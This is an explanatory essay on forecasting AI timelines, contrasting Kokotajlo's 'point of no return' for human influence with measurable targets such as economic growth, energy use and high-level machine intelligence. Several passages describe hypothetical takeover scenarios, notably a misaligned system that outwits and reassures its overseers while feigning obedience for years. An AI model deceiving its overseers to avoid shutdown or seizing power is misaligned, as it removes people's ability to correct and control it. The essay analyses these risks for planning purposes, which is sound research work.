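# Forecasting the date of lost human control instead of the arrival of transformative AI

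## What AI timeline forecasts predict, and what a point of no return is

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence usually give a date for a milestone, such as the year when machines can do any job as well as a person, or when AI makes the world economy grow several times faster than it does now. Researchers, grantmakers and governments use these dates to judge how long they have to prepare. Many of them worry that AI systems will one day escape human control, and milestones of ability or growth may not mark the date that matters for that worry. Since 2020 a few forecasters, the first of them Daniel Kokotajlo, have proposed estimating the date after which people can no longer do much to prevent a catastrophe.

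### Timelines as probability distributions

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date of an event. The forecaster gives one probability that the event will have happened by 2030 and a higher one for 2040. The total may stay below 100%, since the event may never happen. A single quoted year is normally the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The spread around the median can be very wide. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023 about when machines would outperform people at every task. The combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

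To get those figures, the survey team asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, and averaged the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. The answers also depended on the form of the question. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and supplied the years, while the other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. For the same event, the 50% point was 17 years away among people who supplied years and 34 years away among those who supplied probabilities.

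The choice of event can move the date even further. Grace and colleagues asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they said exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both, they told respondents to consider only feasibility, not adoption. The 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labor. This gap is surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should already beat them at every occupation, or be close to it.

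Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap exists. Respondents may have read the question about occupations as one about adoption, despite the instruction, or thought more about physical work. They had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons and other occupations one at a time, which could have made them more cautious. The gap narrowed to 56 years in the next round, which went to researchers in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. If two descriptions of nearly the same event can produce medians more than half a century apart, we can learn little from a timeline until we know exactly which event it is for.

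### The usual targets

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the loosest of the common forecasting targets. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction. It uses the term for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the wording in OpenAI's founding charter. It also lists definitions that compare AI with the mental abilities of a well-educated adult, and others that require a system to form and pursue complex goals of its own.

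People can share a definition of AGI and still disagree about whether it exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online poll in October 2026 of 103 researchers, who were all given the same definition of AGI. In the poll, 22.3% said that AGI already exists and 3.9% said that nobody can ever build it. The poll is small and Playtech's account is second-hand, but it suggests that observers may not agree that AGI has arrived even once it has.

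High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as Grace and colleagues use the term, is a much more demanding standard because it covers every task. Older surveys used the same name for something easier, a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Anyone comparing HLMI dates across surveys therefore has to check which definition the respondents saw.

Transformative AI (TAI), by contrast, is defined by its effect on the world. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a term that did not require AI to match people at everything. AI that could do most of the full-time jobs of 2016 at similar cost would probably qualify, but so might AI that excelled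 at a few branches of science and was poor at everything else, or AI that dramatically improved someone's ability to conduct surveillance.

Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, tried to make this idea precise enough to forecast. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the podcast AXRP, she described transformative AI as software with as much impact on the world as the industrial or agricultural revolution. She also defined it numerically. World economic growth rose tenfold, from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after 1850, and she counts software as transformative if it would speed up growth tenfold again. Growth is now 2% to 3% a year, so the threshold is 20% to 30%, enough to double the world economy every three or four years.

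Her definition assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. Transformative AI in this sense could therefore exist for some time before anyone saw its effect in the growth figures, if regulation or slow adoption kept it from being widely used.

Other forecasters drop the proviso and predict the growth itself. They forecast when gross world product (GWP), the total yearly output of the world economy, will reach a stated growth rate or double within a stated time. In the best-known version, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asks whether a four-year doubling of GWP will finish before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year it takes about 23 years.

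Other forecasts concern AI's part in its own development. An automated coder is an AI system that could do all the programming in an AI company's research. Fully automated AI research and development (AI R&D) means that AI systems also do all or nearly all of the other work, including choosing the questions, designing the experiments and interpreting the results. AI systems already help to write code and design experiments, so the threshold is automation of the whole process. Forecasters watch these milestones because better AI could speed up the research that produces better AI, creating a feedback loop.

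These targets fall at different stages in the spread of a technology. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. The delays between them can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

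Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates one such delay, from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the delay is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten. With delays of this size, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

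Forecasters often predict a proxy, a measurable quantity that they expect to move together with the one they care about. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra's forecast treated computing power as the main bottleneck to AI progress, which let her use the amount of computation as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI. Similarly, someone who fears a loss of human control but forecasts economic growth is using growth as a proxy, and the forecast is useful only to the extent that growth is linked to the loss of control.

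### Misalignment, takeover and takeoff

In the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) divided the dangers into two kinds. Strategic risks depend on how governments, companies and other influential actors respond to the technology. Misalignment risks depend on whether AI systems will reliably do what people want. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers meant it to have. It may have no other fault, and may pursue the wrong goals very competently.

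Developers can switch off or retrain a weak misaligned AI system, so misalignment alone does not threaten human control. The fear is of misaligned systems capable enough to resist correction. The most extreme outcome feared is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over the world against human wishes. According to Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, most people picture takeover as an AI or group of AIs "firmly in political control of the world", giving orders to humans and holding a monopoly on violence.

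Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff might last weeks or months, and a slow one years or decades. The length affects how much time people would have to notice problems and respond. There is no agreed scale for "far beyond human-level", so some writers again use economic growth as a proxy, this time for the speed of AI progress. Christiano's question about doublings is one such measure. He calls takeoff slow if GWP completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling starts.

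### The point of no return

Before take-off, a plane's crew work out a decision speed, the highest speed at which they can still abandon the take-off and stop on the runway. Passing it is normally harmless because the plane then climbs away. But if a jammed control will keep the plane on the ground, an accident is nearly certain once it passes that speed, even though it rolls on undamaged for several more seconds. An investigator who wanted to know when the crew could last have saved the plane would look for the moment it passed the decision speed, not the moment it ran off the end of the runway.

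The decision speed also depends on the crew's ability to stop, so a wet surface lowers it and a longer runway raises it. Similarly, a point of no return (PONR) for AI depends on people's ability to act. It is the time at which a stated group loses most of its present ability to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, and it is "AI-induced" if AI causes the loss. The group has to be stated because different people have different means of control. For example, a government that can order a data centre to shut down might keep its influence long after outside researchers had lost theirs. Kokotajlo means the people who work on reducing AI risk, including himself. He adds that their influence might decline over several years, in which case "point" would be a simplification.

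Talk of "when AI takes over" tends to run three dates together:

- the date the capability exists, when someone first has an AI system able to do the thing in question;
- the date control is lost, after which people can neither keep control nor regain it;
- the date the loss becomes visible, when AI systems openly disregard human orders or a catastrophe is under way.

These events can happen years apart. Suppose a company finishes training a misaligned system in January, and the system can already outwit its overseers. At that point, they could still delete it. By June, it runs much of the company's research and computer security, and it has reassured every official with the power to shut it down. It keeps following instructions for another three years because it has no reason yet to stop. The system had the capability in January and people lost control around June, but the public doesn't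 learn of either until three years later. World economic growth could take off at any time in this scenario, or not at all.

The dates don't have to come in that order, either. If the overseers in the example had caught the problem in February, the capability would have existed without any loss of control. Control could also be lost before the dangerous system exists. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, allows that a point of no return might fall on the day an advanced misaligned system finishes training, or years earlier if less advanced AI had already sent events off course. Adding a standard delay to an AGI forecast therefore can't give the date of lost control, because the gap might be long, short or even negative.

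Published timelines mostly predict when a capability will exist or when it will have economic effects, which observers may be able to measure. Kokotajlo argues that forecasters should instead predict the point of no return, which people could pass without noticing.

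## The case for forecasting the point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, a short post on the forum LessWrong dated 21 October 2020, Kokotajlo argues that the date worth predicting is "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". He thinks this could come years before familiar milestones such as a four-year doubling of gross world product or the deployment of superhuman AGI.

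### The career question

People who want to reduce AI risk often consider AI timelines when choosing a career, because some careers take much longer than others to have any effect. A student who earns a doctorate and then builds a research group might not influence AI development for ten years. If AI takes over in eight, she has chosen the wrong plan. Kokotajlo accepts this reasoning, but he thinks it goes slightly wrong when people picture the takeover as AIs in open political control, because it could be too late for the student's plan long before that.

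He argues that people use timelines to decide what to do, and that an action meant to prevent a catastrophe helps only if it takes effect while people can still change the outcome. He concludes that the date that matters for the decision is when they lose that ability, whatever else has or hasn't happened by then.

Suppose the student expects AIs to be openly in charge by 2045, and expects her own work to start making a difference nine years earlier, in 2036. If in 2033 people lose most of their ability to prevent the takeover, her work will come three years too late, even if her forecast for 2045 is right.

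The logic is hard to dispute, and Kokotajlo himself calls the idea obvious. But it matters in practice only if years could separate the point of no return from the milestones that people already forecast. The post supports that claim with three short examples and no estimates, so it shows at most that such a gap is possible.

### Ord and the time of action

Kokotajlo says that Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, had already made basically the same point about existential risk, the risk that humanity permanently loses its long-term potential. He quotes Ord from *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an 80,000 Hours podcast episode published that March, when Ord's book *The Precipice* came out.

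Ord estimates that humanity has a one in six chance of failing to get through this century with its potential intact. He includes catastrophes that become unavoidable this century but happen later. For example, climate change might make the collapse of civilisation unavoidable this century, even if the collapse itself comes in a later one. He thinks people should focus on "the time of action", when they can still do something, rather than the time when the event happens.

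He gave the example of an asteroid. The critical time is the last moment when people could launch a mission to deflect it or start storing enough food to survive the impact. On Ord's definition, the existential catastrophe happens then, not when the asteroid kills people.

His figure for AI follows the same rule. He put the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%, and the chance that they then lose control of their future at 20%, which gives 10% overall. Wiblin and colleagues record that Ord described this as the chance that humanity loses control of the future this century, so the figure includes cases where the worst effects come later.

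Ord needed the idea of a point of no return to decide which century a catastrophe belongs to. Kokotajlo wanted to use it to choose between plans that differ by a few years, which requires a much more precise date.

### Three examples

In Kokotajlo's first example, a developer has built an AI agent with superhuman abilities but still keeps it cut off from the outside world. Nobody knows how to align it with its developers' goals. Other developers will soon build their own versions, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. They will release unaligned systems, and only the first developer's unaligned system will be able to oppose them.

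The people working on AI risk have lost their chance to persuade the rivals. They can still keep the first system locked up, but doing so would no longer prevent a catastrophe. An outsider would notice nothing, because nobody has yet released a dangerous system. Kokotajlo writes that even after the release, it could take years for AIs to conquer the world.

It is too late because persuading the rivals would take longer than they need to reach release. If it would take two years to convince them and they are eighteen months from release, the effort had to start at least six months ago, possibly before the first system had finished training. The example also assumes that nobody solves alignment in those eighteen months and that no government steps in. If either is a realistic hope, the point of no return hasn't arrived.

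The next example is an economic boom in which weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy and are beginning to drive a slow takeoff. AI capabilities are improving much faster than AI safety techniques. Because companies are making so much money, there is too much political opposition to slowing down or to keeping AIs out of positions of power. The risk reducers wish they had done more safety research earlier, or built a political movement while there was less opposition.

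They have lost their political opportunity. People would certainly notice the boom, but it would look like prosperity. No AI has disobeyed anyone, and growth may still be far below the rates used to define transformative AI. However, the word "point" fits this example badly, since opposition would probably grow gradually along with revenue. Opposition can also weaken, for instance after a serious accident, so this would be a point of no return only if any such change came too late.

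The last example needs the least capable AI, with systems that are good at persuasion and not much else. Powerful ideological factions have more money and data than the risk reducers, so they have better persuasion tools. Everything has become so politicised that AI companies and governments cannot be persuaded to take AI risk seriously. Alternatively, the risk reducers' community has broken up, or has become worse at seeking the truth and finding effective plans.

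In this example, they have lost either their audience or their own judgement. Nobody has built an AI that could take over, so forecasters watching for advanced capabilities or rapid growth would see no sign of trouble except bitter politics, which has many other possible causes. This differs greatly from the usual idea of an AI takeover because no AI system in the example is trying to gain power.

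### Whose influence, measured from when

Kokotajlo adds that if influence declines gradually, the decline may have begun years ago and still be going on. The point of no return might then seem to be already in the past, at least partly.

Kokotajlo ruled out that reading in the comments under *The date of AI Takeover*, during LessWrong's later review of posts from 2020. One critic objected that the post treats the point of no return as a fact about the world. Kokotajlo replied that it is relative to a "we", which can be a group or a single person, with some current influence that could shrink drastically. He measures the loss from the influence the group has now, so the point of no return is when most of that influence disappears, even if the group had much more five years ago.

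The date therefore depends on when someone asks, so two forecasters writing ten years apart could give different dates and both be right. Kokotajlo later gave an example: the point of no return for people in 2010 might have been the founding of OpenAI, while for people at the time he wrote it could still be years away. Defining the date this way helps with planning, because a group that has already lost most of its influence still has something to protect and a date to work towards. It also means that a group could pass two points of no return, first losing most of its influence and later losing most of what was left.

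The choice of group matters just as much. Ord's asteroid example is about humanity as a whole. In Kokotajlo's persuasion example, humanity still has the means to prevent the catastrophe, but the risk reducers can't get anyone to use them. A forecast based only on what humanity could physically do would put the point of no return much later.

In an edit to the post, Kokotajlo separated AI-induced points of no return from others. A nuclear war or a pandemic could also end a group's ability to reduce AI risk, but we can't predict when one will happen from a forecast of AI progress. Discussions of AI timelines and takeoff speeds should therefore be about the AI-induced kind. But someone deciding whether to go to graduate school should consider both kinds, since a war could make the degree useless just as AI could.

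### The first forecasts of an AI-induced point of no return

Kokotajlo made the idea central to his later work. When he collected his posts on the subject as *Takeoff and Takeover in the Past and Future*, he recommended this one and "Against GDP as a metric", his December 2020 follow-up on economic definitions of timelines, to anyone who would read only two. He also began to abbreviate "AI-induced point of no return" as "AI-PONR". In a comment on one of Karnofsky's posts about AI forecasting, he wrote that AI-PONR should be the milestone instead of transformative AI, and that it would probably come earlier.

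He attached a date to it in November 2021, in response to *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (Karnofsky, 2021). "Biological anchors" is Cotra's computation-based forecast, which uses the human brain as one of its reference points. Karnofsky argued that the method is too crude to identify the most likely year but can show which dates would be surprising. He would be at least mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, so he put the probability of its arrival by then at about 50%. He put the probability of its arrival by 2036 at 10% or more.

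In a comment the next day, Kokotajlo applied Karnofsky's wording to a different event, saying he would be mildly surprised if there were no AI-PONR by 2036. He expected transformative AI to follow within five years, and possibly within five seconds if takeoff was very fast.

The choice of target explains little of the 24-year gap between 2036 and 2060. If transformative AI follows the point of no return by at most five years, Kokotajlo would have been mildly surprised not to see it by about 2041, which is still nearly two decades before Karnofsky's date. Most of their disagreement was about how fast AI would progress.

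Kokotajlo expected an early date because he thought several kinds of AI could each bring about a point of no return. He listed persuasion tools good enough to cause major ideological strife, AI that speeds up research and development (which would quickly lead to something else that brought it about), capable systems that can plan and understand their strategic situation, and anything he hadn't thought of. He also thought AI developers could reach these by several routes.

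When Karnofsky suggested assigning a probability to each route, Kokotajlo made a rough attempt. He imagined that it was 2030 and that hardware and algorithms had kept improving, and spending had kept growing, at the rates Cotra projected. Part of the calculation depends on a task's "horizon", roughly the length of each attempt an AI makes while learning it. Tasks with long horizons take much more computation to learn.

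| Route to AI-PONR by 2030, if these trends continue | Kokotajlo's probability |
|---|---|
| At least one of the necessary tasks has a short horizon | 65% |
| A network smaller than the human brain can learn one of the tasks | 20% |
| A brain-sized network trained on short tasks generalises to one of them | 60% |
| Several AI systems can divide one of the tasks between them | 25% |
| Researchers find a new approach as important as deep learning was | 33% |
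| A much larger version of EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from little data, is enough | 20% |

If the six routes were independent, the chance that at least one would work would be about 95%. Kokotajlo put the total at around 80% and said the figures were off the cuff. His actual probability for 2030 was lower, because the trends might not continue and he gave some weight to the views of Karnofsky, Cotra and Christiano.

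Karnofsky thought the probabilities were too high and pointed out that the routes were not independent. He also asked why the argument was any better than it would have been in 1970 or 1990, when people could also have imagined many routes. Kokotajlo answered that fifteen years earlier the only plausible route had been an unprecedented breakthrough, whereas now there were several. He admitted that he could not prove he would have been less optimistic about AI progress in 2006.

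They also disagreed about persuasion. Karnofsky doubted that persuasion tools could cause a point of no return unless they were powerful enough to get more than half the population to do whatever their users wanted. Kokotajlo instead expected propaganda and censorship to keep getting cheaper and more effective, and ideological conflict to make governments and technology companies worse at dealing with a difficult new problem. He thought the handling of COVID already showed some of this.

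Karnofsky replied that societies' ability to respond to new problems has probably risen and fallen unpredictably throughout history. He added that the same reasoning would have predicted earlier points of no return from inventions such as radio and television. Kokotajlo called this a good argument, but said that radio and television had partly enabled totalitarianism, so nothing unprecedented would have to happen. Neither had good measurements of how much persuasion tools change people's minds, and both wanted more research. The answer mattered a lot to Kokotajlo's 65% for short-horizon tasks, which included 50% for persuasion, 25% for research and 15% for unknown tasks. Without persuasion, the total could have been at most 40%.

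Kokotajlo gave about a 20% chance that AI-PONR would come within five years, or by around the end of 2026. He said that if it didn't, he would adjust his timelines in the usual way. To do that, forecasters must be able to tell whether it has happened, which would be difficult in any of his three examples. Later in the exchange, he conceded that he didn't have good metrics for AI-PONR or good forecasts of it, and said he was working on the problem. He revised the concept in September 2022.

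## The case for keeping measurable milestones

Kokotajlo's 20% chance of AI-PONR by around the end of 2026 may be impossible to check. Someone can agree with him that lost control is what matters and still think this is reason enough to forecast capabilities or economic effects instead. On this view, we will learn more about the date of lost control from forecasts we can check.

### Scores and disagreements

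A resolvable question is one whose answer observers can agree on once the date in question arrives. "Will the US economy grow by more than 5% in 2040?" is resolvable because the US government publishes the figure. People who forecast such questions can find out how accurate they are. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a lower score is better. Someone who gave an event a 20% chance scores 0.04 if it doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does.

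One score shows very little, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. But if a forecaster gives 20% to dozens of events and half of them happen, she will learn that her probabilities are too low. Kokotajlo's 20% can't contribute to a record like this. At the start of 2027, one person might think the risk reducers had lost most of their influence and score him at 0.64, while another might think they still had it and score him at 0.04. The two could agree about everything that had happened in the previous five years, so checking the facts again wouldn't settle their disagreement.

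A vague target also makes it hard to tell whether two people disagree. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a debate between Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, who both forecast when US economic growth would exceed 5% a year. Erdil's median was between 2055 and 2060, and Barnett's between 2035 and 2040. Since they were forecasting the same event, the gap of about twenty years must come from different beliefs about the world. Erdil, for instance, thought that AI had been slow to improve at common sense, independent action and routine physical work, and that these were harder than mathematics or programming. They can argue about that, and eventually check whose date was closer against growth figures.

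If they had each given a date for the point of no return, the difference between their dates might have had nothing to do with AI progress. They might have had different groups in mind, or disagreed about how much influence counts as "most". *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists "Forecasting very different things while using the same words" as one of 14 common mistakes. Resolvable questions don't remove every misunderstanding, as the survey results on tasks and occupations showed, but they make this mistake much easier to notice.

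### Stein-Perlman's two complaints

To operationalise a concept is to define it in a way observers can check. In "Operationalizing timelines" (2023), AI strategy researcher Zach Stein-Perlman found faults in all the usual forecasting targets, including the point of no return. He said the subject was messy and that he didn't have answers.

He wanted a target that tracks something people care about and is easy to forecast. He thought it might also help if the target were simple or concrete, and if it depended only on facts about the AI systems. AGI does badly by these standards because people use the term loosely, and because we care more about what a system can do than about how general it is. HLMI is more precise, but he expected it to come after the events people should watch for.

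His objection to transformative AI is about the original definition, which requires AI to "precipitate" a transition like the industrial revolution. Suppose that the AI of 2025 would take ten years to transform the world if progress stopped there, while the AI of 2026 would take one year. The 2026 systems bring about the transition, but the 2025 systems were already good enough to cause one eventually. The definition doesn't make clear whether the 2025 systems were transformative. Some forecasters think that existing AI would eventually transform the world without further progress, so on one reading of the definition, they believe transformative AI is already here.

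The first of Stein-Perlman's two complaints about the point of no return was that people might lose their influence gradually, without crossing any threshold. Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen, but it doesn't by itself rule out a forecast. Economic growth also speeds up gradually, and because statisticians measure output, forecasters can choose a growth rate and predict when growth will pass it. The bigger problem is that nobody has a unit for a group's ability to reduce AI risk, so nobody can say when half of it has gone.

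The second complaint was that any forecast of the point of no return depends on forecasts of narrower events. Each forecasting method suits particular targets. Cotra's biological anchors, for example, most directly estimate when AI will have humanlike capabilities, and economic models estimate growth. Someone forecasting the loss of control must start from estimates like these and then judge how the predicted events would affect people's influence.

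Kokotajlo's own estimate in 2021 had this structure. The complaint is a strong argument for publishing the narrower forecasts, because other people can check and use them even if they disagree about what follows, but it is a weaker argument for publishing only those. A doctor who wants to know when a patient will need surgery has to forecast the tumour's growth and also decide what size is dangerous.

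Stein-Perlman also doubted that forecasters should concentrate on one threshold. He quoted another researcher, Michael Aird, who thought it might be more useful for some purposes to know when AI would reach various lesser capabilities, in what order, and how far apart. For instance, if highly persuasive AI came five years before AI that could automate research, people worried about Kokotajlo's persuasion scenario would need to act much sooner than those worried about automated research.

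### Output, share prices and energy

Gross world product (GWP) is meant to capture the widespread use of AI in the economy. Economists publish estimates of it every year, so forecasters can start checking their predictions before transformative AI arrives. People have told Kokotajlo that anyone who gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 should also give close to a 50% chance to GWP growing by 8% a year by 2025, because progress is usually continuous. The world economy grew by far less than 8% in 2025, so anyone who had accepted this argument should have moved their date for transformative AI later.

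Kokotajlo thought that growth in gross world product (GWP) might stay normal while companies slowly deployed new technology, and then jump from 3% a year to 300% without a period at 30% in between. Normal growth in 2025 was therefore consistent with his view. Checking GWP early is a good way to test forecasts of gradual acceleration, but it can't test forecasts of a sudden one.

Kokotajlo called the market value of the leading AI projects a significantly better proxy than gross world product (GWP), and said he would like to see someone explore the idea. He was responding to the objection that major commercial uses of AI would probably come before the point of no return, so their absence was some evidence against short timelines. Market value could reveal those uses earlier than GWP because it depends on the profits investors expect, so it can rise long before a company's products have spread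 through the economy.

A company's value is an imperfect milestone because it also changes with interest rates, and competition can keep profits low even when the technology is extremely powerful. A government project has no share price. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, rival superpowers keep most of the world's best AI research for themselves and nobody can buy it, so neither GWP nor share prices would be much use.

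Matthew Barnett proposed a measure that should respond to a takeover as well as to a boom. On Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts, he asked when the world will first use more than 1.3 times as much energy as in any earlier year (*In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130%*). Comparing with every earlier year prevents a recovery from counting. If energy use fell from 100 units to 70 during a war and then returned to 95, it would have risen 36% in a year but still be below its old peak.

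The milestone is based on energy because a takeover might make economic statistics useless. If AIs seized the world's resources for their own purposes, human incomes and markets could collapse, and measured GWP could fall even as AIs rapidly built factories and data centres, which would still need power. An economic boom driven by AI under human control would probably also need much more power, so a forecaster can include both possibilities without judging which is more likely.

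Asking when world energy use will rise by 30% in a year is a clever way to date an AI takeover, but it dates the wrong part of one. AIs would have to build an enormous number of power stations to cause such a rise, and people could have lost control long before construction started. If AIs took power quietly and left industry much as it was, the takeover wouldn't affect the answer at all.

Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) applies the same test as the energy question to economic output. If energy use were likely to jump without GDP, the difference between the two forecasts might show how much people feared a takeover. But in October 2025, the median for energy was 18 years later than the median for GDP, and it came from a much smaller group. Forecasters may have expected the economy to grow without using energy at the same rate, and the comparison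 can't separate that expectation from their views about takeover.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that any proxy for the point of no return will be imperfect, and that gross world product (GWP) is at least "concrete and easy to measure". He replied that an imprecise definition of what we care about is better than a precise definition of something else. People can work on making an imprecise definition more precise, but measuring the wrong thing more precisely won't make it relevant. He was also optimistic about finding better proxies than GWP.

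He treated takeoff speeds the same way. He proposed defining a slow takeoff by conditions in the period before the first major potential point of no return, rather than by how fast GWP doubles. He looked at conditions such as whether smaller failures had given people a warning, whether many projects were close to the lead, and how worried people had become. He admitted that his definition lacked precise criteria, but thought this was acceptable.

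Kokotajlo's reply works well against anyone who chooses GWP merely because the figures exist. If growth and control are only loosely connected, someone could forecast growth accurately for twenty years and learn almost nothing about control. But the reply doesn't explain how to score a forecast of the point of no return or settle a disagreement about one. Someone would still have to define the term precisely, and almost a year later Kokotajlo said he still had no good metrics.

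### The exchange over Ord's definition

The same argument began again in 2026 over a different vague target. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay mainly about planning under deep uncertainty, Ord (2026) defended using terms without sharp boundaries. He compared forecasters to hikers who see a mountain rising into the clouds. The hikers can sensibly pack ropes for the stretch where they won't see far, although no particular step will take them into the cloud. Once they reach the thin mist at its edge, asking "are we in the cloud?" is no longer very useful. He thought this was already starting to happen with AGI, since a piece in *Nature* that February had argued that the best existing systems qualified.

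For his own forecasts, he chose the point where AI is capable enough to cause dramatic changes to civilisation. His examples were AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, AI that has made 50% of people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

A commenter on Ord's essay, which he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 19 March, objected that his milestones differ a lot from one another and are all vague. The commenter didn't know how to define "AI could take over from humanity" in measurable terms, and expected people to argue for years about whether it was true, as they have about AGI. The commenter was also unsure how to distinguish permanently unemployable people from unemployed ones. Borrowing Ord's point about the cloud, the commenter warned that his milestones would become less useful as we approached them.

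Ord's essay partly supports this complaint. He presents the three milestones as alternatives, but his own probability distribution is for AI that could take over if misaligned *and* is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. If those happen five years apart, the first definition gives a date five years earlier than the second.

He agreed in his reply that the milestones were vague and could be reached at different times, but he knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. He wanted to know by when people must have solved alignment or paused AI development. If he instead forecast when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, a definition other forecasters had used, he would also have to forecast how that date relates to that deadline.

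He added that the precise figure leads forecasters to focus on the wrong thing. The date depends heavily on the last 1% of jobs, some of which may stay with humans because the law requires a responsible person or customers value a personal relationship. Forecasters could spend a lot of effort on these jobs without learning anything about the danger.

### The forecast that links the milestone to the deadline

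Ord's point can be written as a sum:

deadline = date of the milestone + gap between the milestone and the deadline

Forecasters can test their estimates of when a resolvable milestone will arrive, but they also need to estimate the gap between that date and the loss of human control. Someone who forecasts the date of lost control directly is still estimating that gap, but implicitly.

Commenters discussing Ord's essay on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how long after transformative AI it would take for AI to become able to take over. One found it plausible that this would happen years after AI had made half of people unemployable and doubled the rate of technological progress. Another, Kaarel, thought a long delay made little sense. Kaarel argued that by then a huge number of AI systems would probably be doing AI research, and conceptual work on algorithms would go more than 100 times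 faster, unless strong regulation prevented it. Kaarel also thought that ten years of human work on algorithms, followed by at most a month of training, would be enough to get from AI at the level of the best humans to AI far beyond them. At 100 times the speed, those ten years of work would take a little over five weeks, so the whole delay, including training, would be less than ten weeks.

The first commenter replied that AI might have very uneven abilities. For several years, it might be able to do most economically valuable work with little supervision while remaining worse than people at some kinds of thinking. Humans might then still have to direct the research, which would speed up much less. Another objection was that AI researchers would soon use up the easier improvements and have to wait for better chips. Kaarel answered with an estimate that the cost of training a particular language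 model had fallen 600-fold in seven years, with hardware accounting for only a factor of six. The remaining factor of 100 suggests that a lot of progress is possible without new chips, though it doesn't show that AI could make that progress in weeks. The first commenter became less certain but didn't adopt Kaarel's view.

Two forecasters could both correctly predict that half of people will become unemployable in 2040, yet one might expect AI capable of takeover in the spring of that year and the other not until 2044. We couldn't tell which of them to believe from their accuracy on the employment question. We would get the first direct evidence about the gap between the milestone and takeover-capable AI only after the milestone, when, on Kaarel's estimate, about two months would be left.

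## The case for planning around a critical period ("crunch time")

If Kaarel is right that only about two months separate a recognisable milestone from AI that could take over, what people do in those months and what they have ready when they begin will matter enormously. Some people who work on AI risk therefore plan for a period instead of a date. They usually call this period crunch time, and they expect a few decisions made during it to largely settle how the arrival of very powerful AI turns out, while people can still affect those decisions.

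Someone planning around crunch time has to consider when it will start as well as when it will end, because skills, money and trusted contacts take years to acquire. But writers have used "crunch time" for periods ranging from a day to a century, so two people who disagree about whether it has begun may only be defining it differently.

### From a century to the last few months

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to argue that advanced AI could end humanity, used "crunch time" for the whole present era. He compared it to the hour before a final exam, when students study as much as they can. This usage conveys urgency, but it doesn't help anyone choose between a two-year plan and a ten-year plan, because both fall within the period.

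In 2021, Eli Tyre used "final crunch time" for the last few months or years before the deadline, and "crunch time" for this century. He had sometimes heard people claim that most of the research on aligning AI with human goals would happen in that final period. If this was true, he reasoned, the main job in 2021 was to equip the people who would do that research.

Tyre expected alignment research to become more experimental in final crunch time. In 2021 it was mostly theoretical, partly because researchers had no powerful systems to experiment on. By final crunch time they would have systems built like the ones they needed to align and capable enough to fail in realistic ways, so they could try a method, watch it fail and quickly try another.

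Tyre acknowledged that some researchers think correcting visible failures only pushes an AI system towards harmful strategies that nobody has noticed, so people need a thorough theory first. He replied that theoretical understanding often follows practical skill. Even if he is right about other technologies, final crunch time might be too short for the theory to catch up.

He first suggested that alignment researchers make sure they would be able to work with the most advanced systems and get their methods adopted. He also wanted them to learn relevant subjects in advance and practise picking up new AI tools, since useful ones might appear monthly or more often. For a week or a month each year, a team could spend freely on getting more done, to learn which expensive kinds of help would be worth buying in an emergency. He suggested working out how much rest produces the most good research,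 because people would be tempted to work too long. One reader proposed fire drills, in which a team spends a day or a week acting as if an AI company had just announced a breakthrough.

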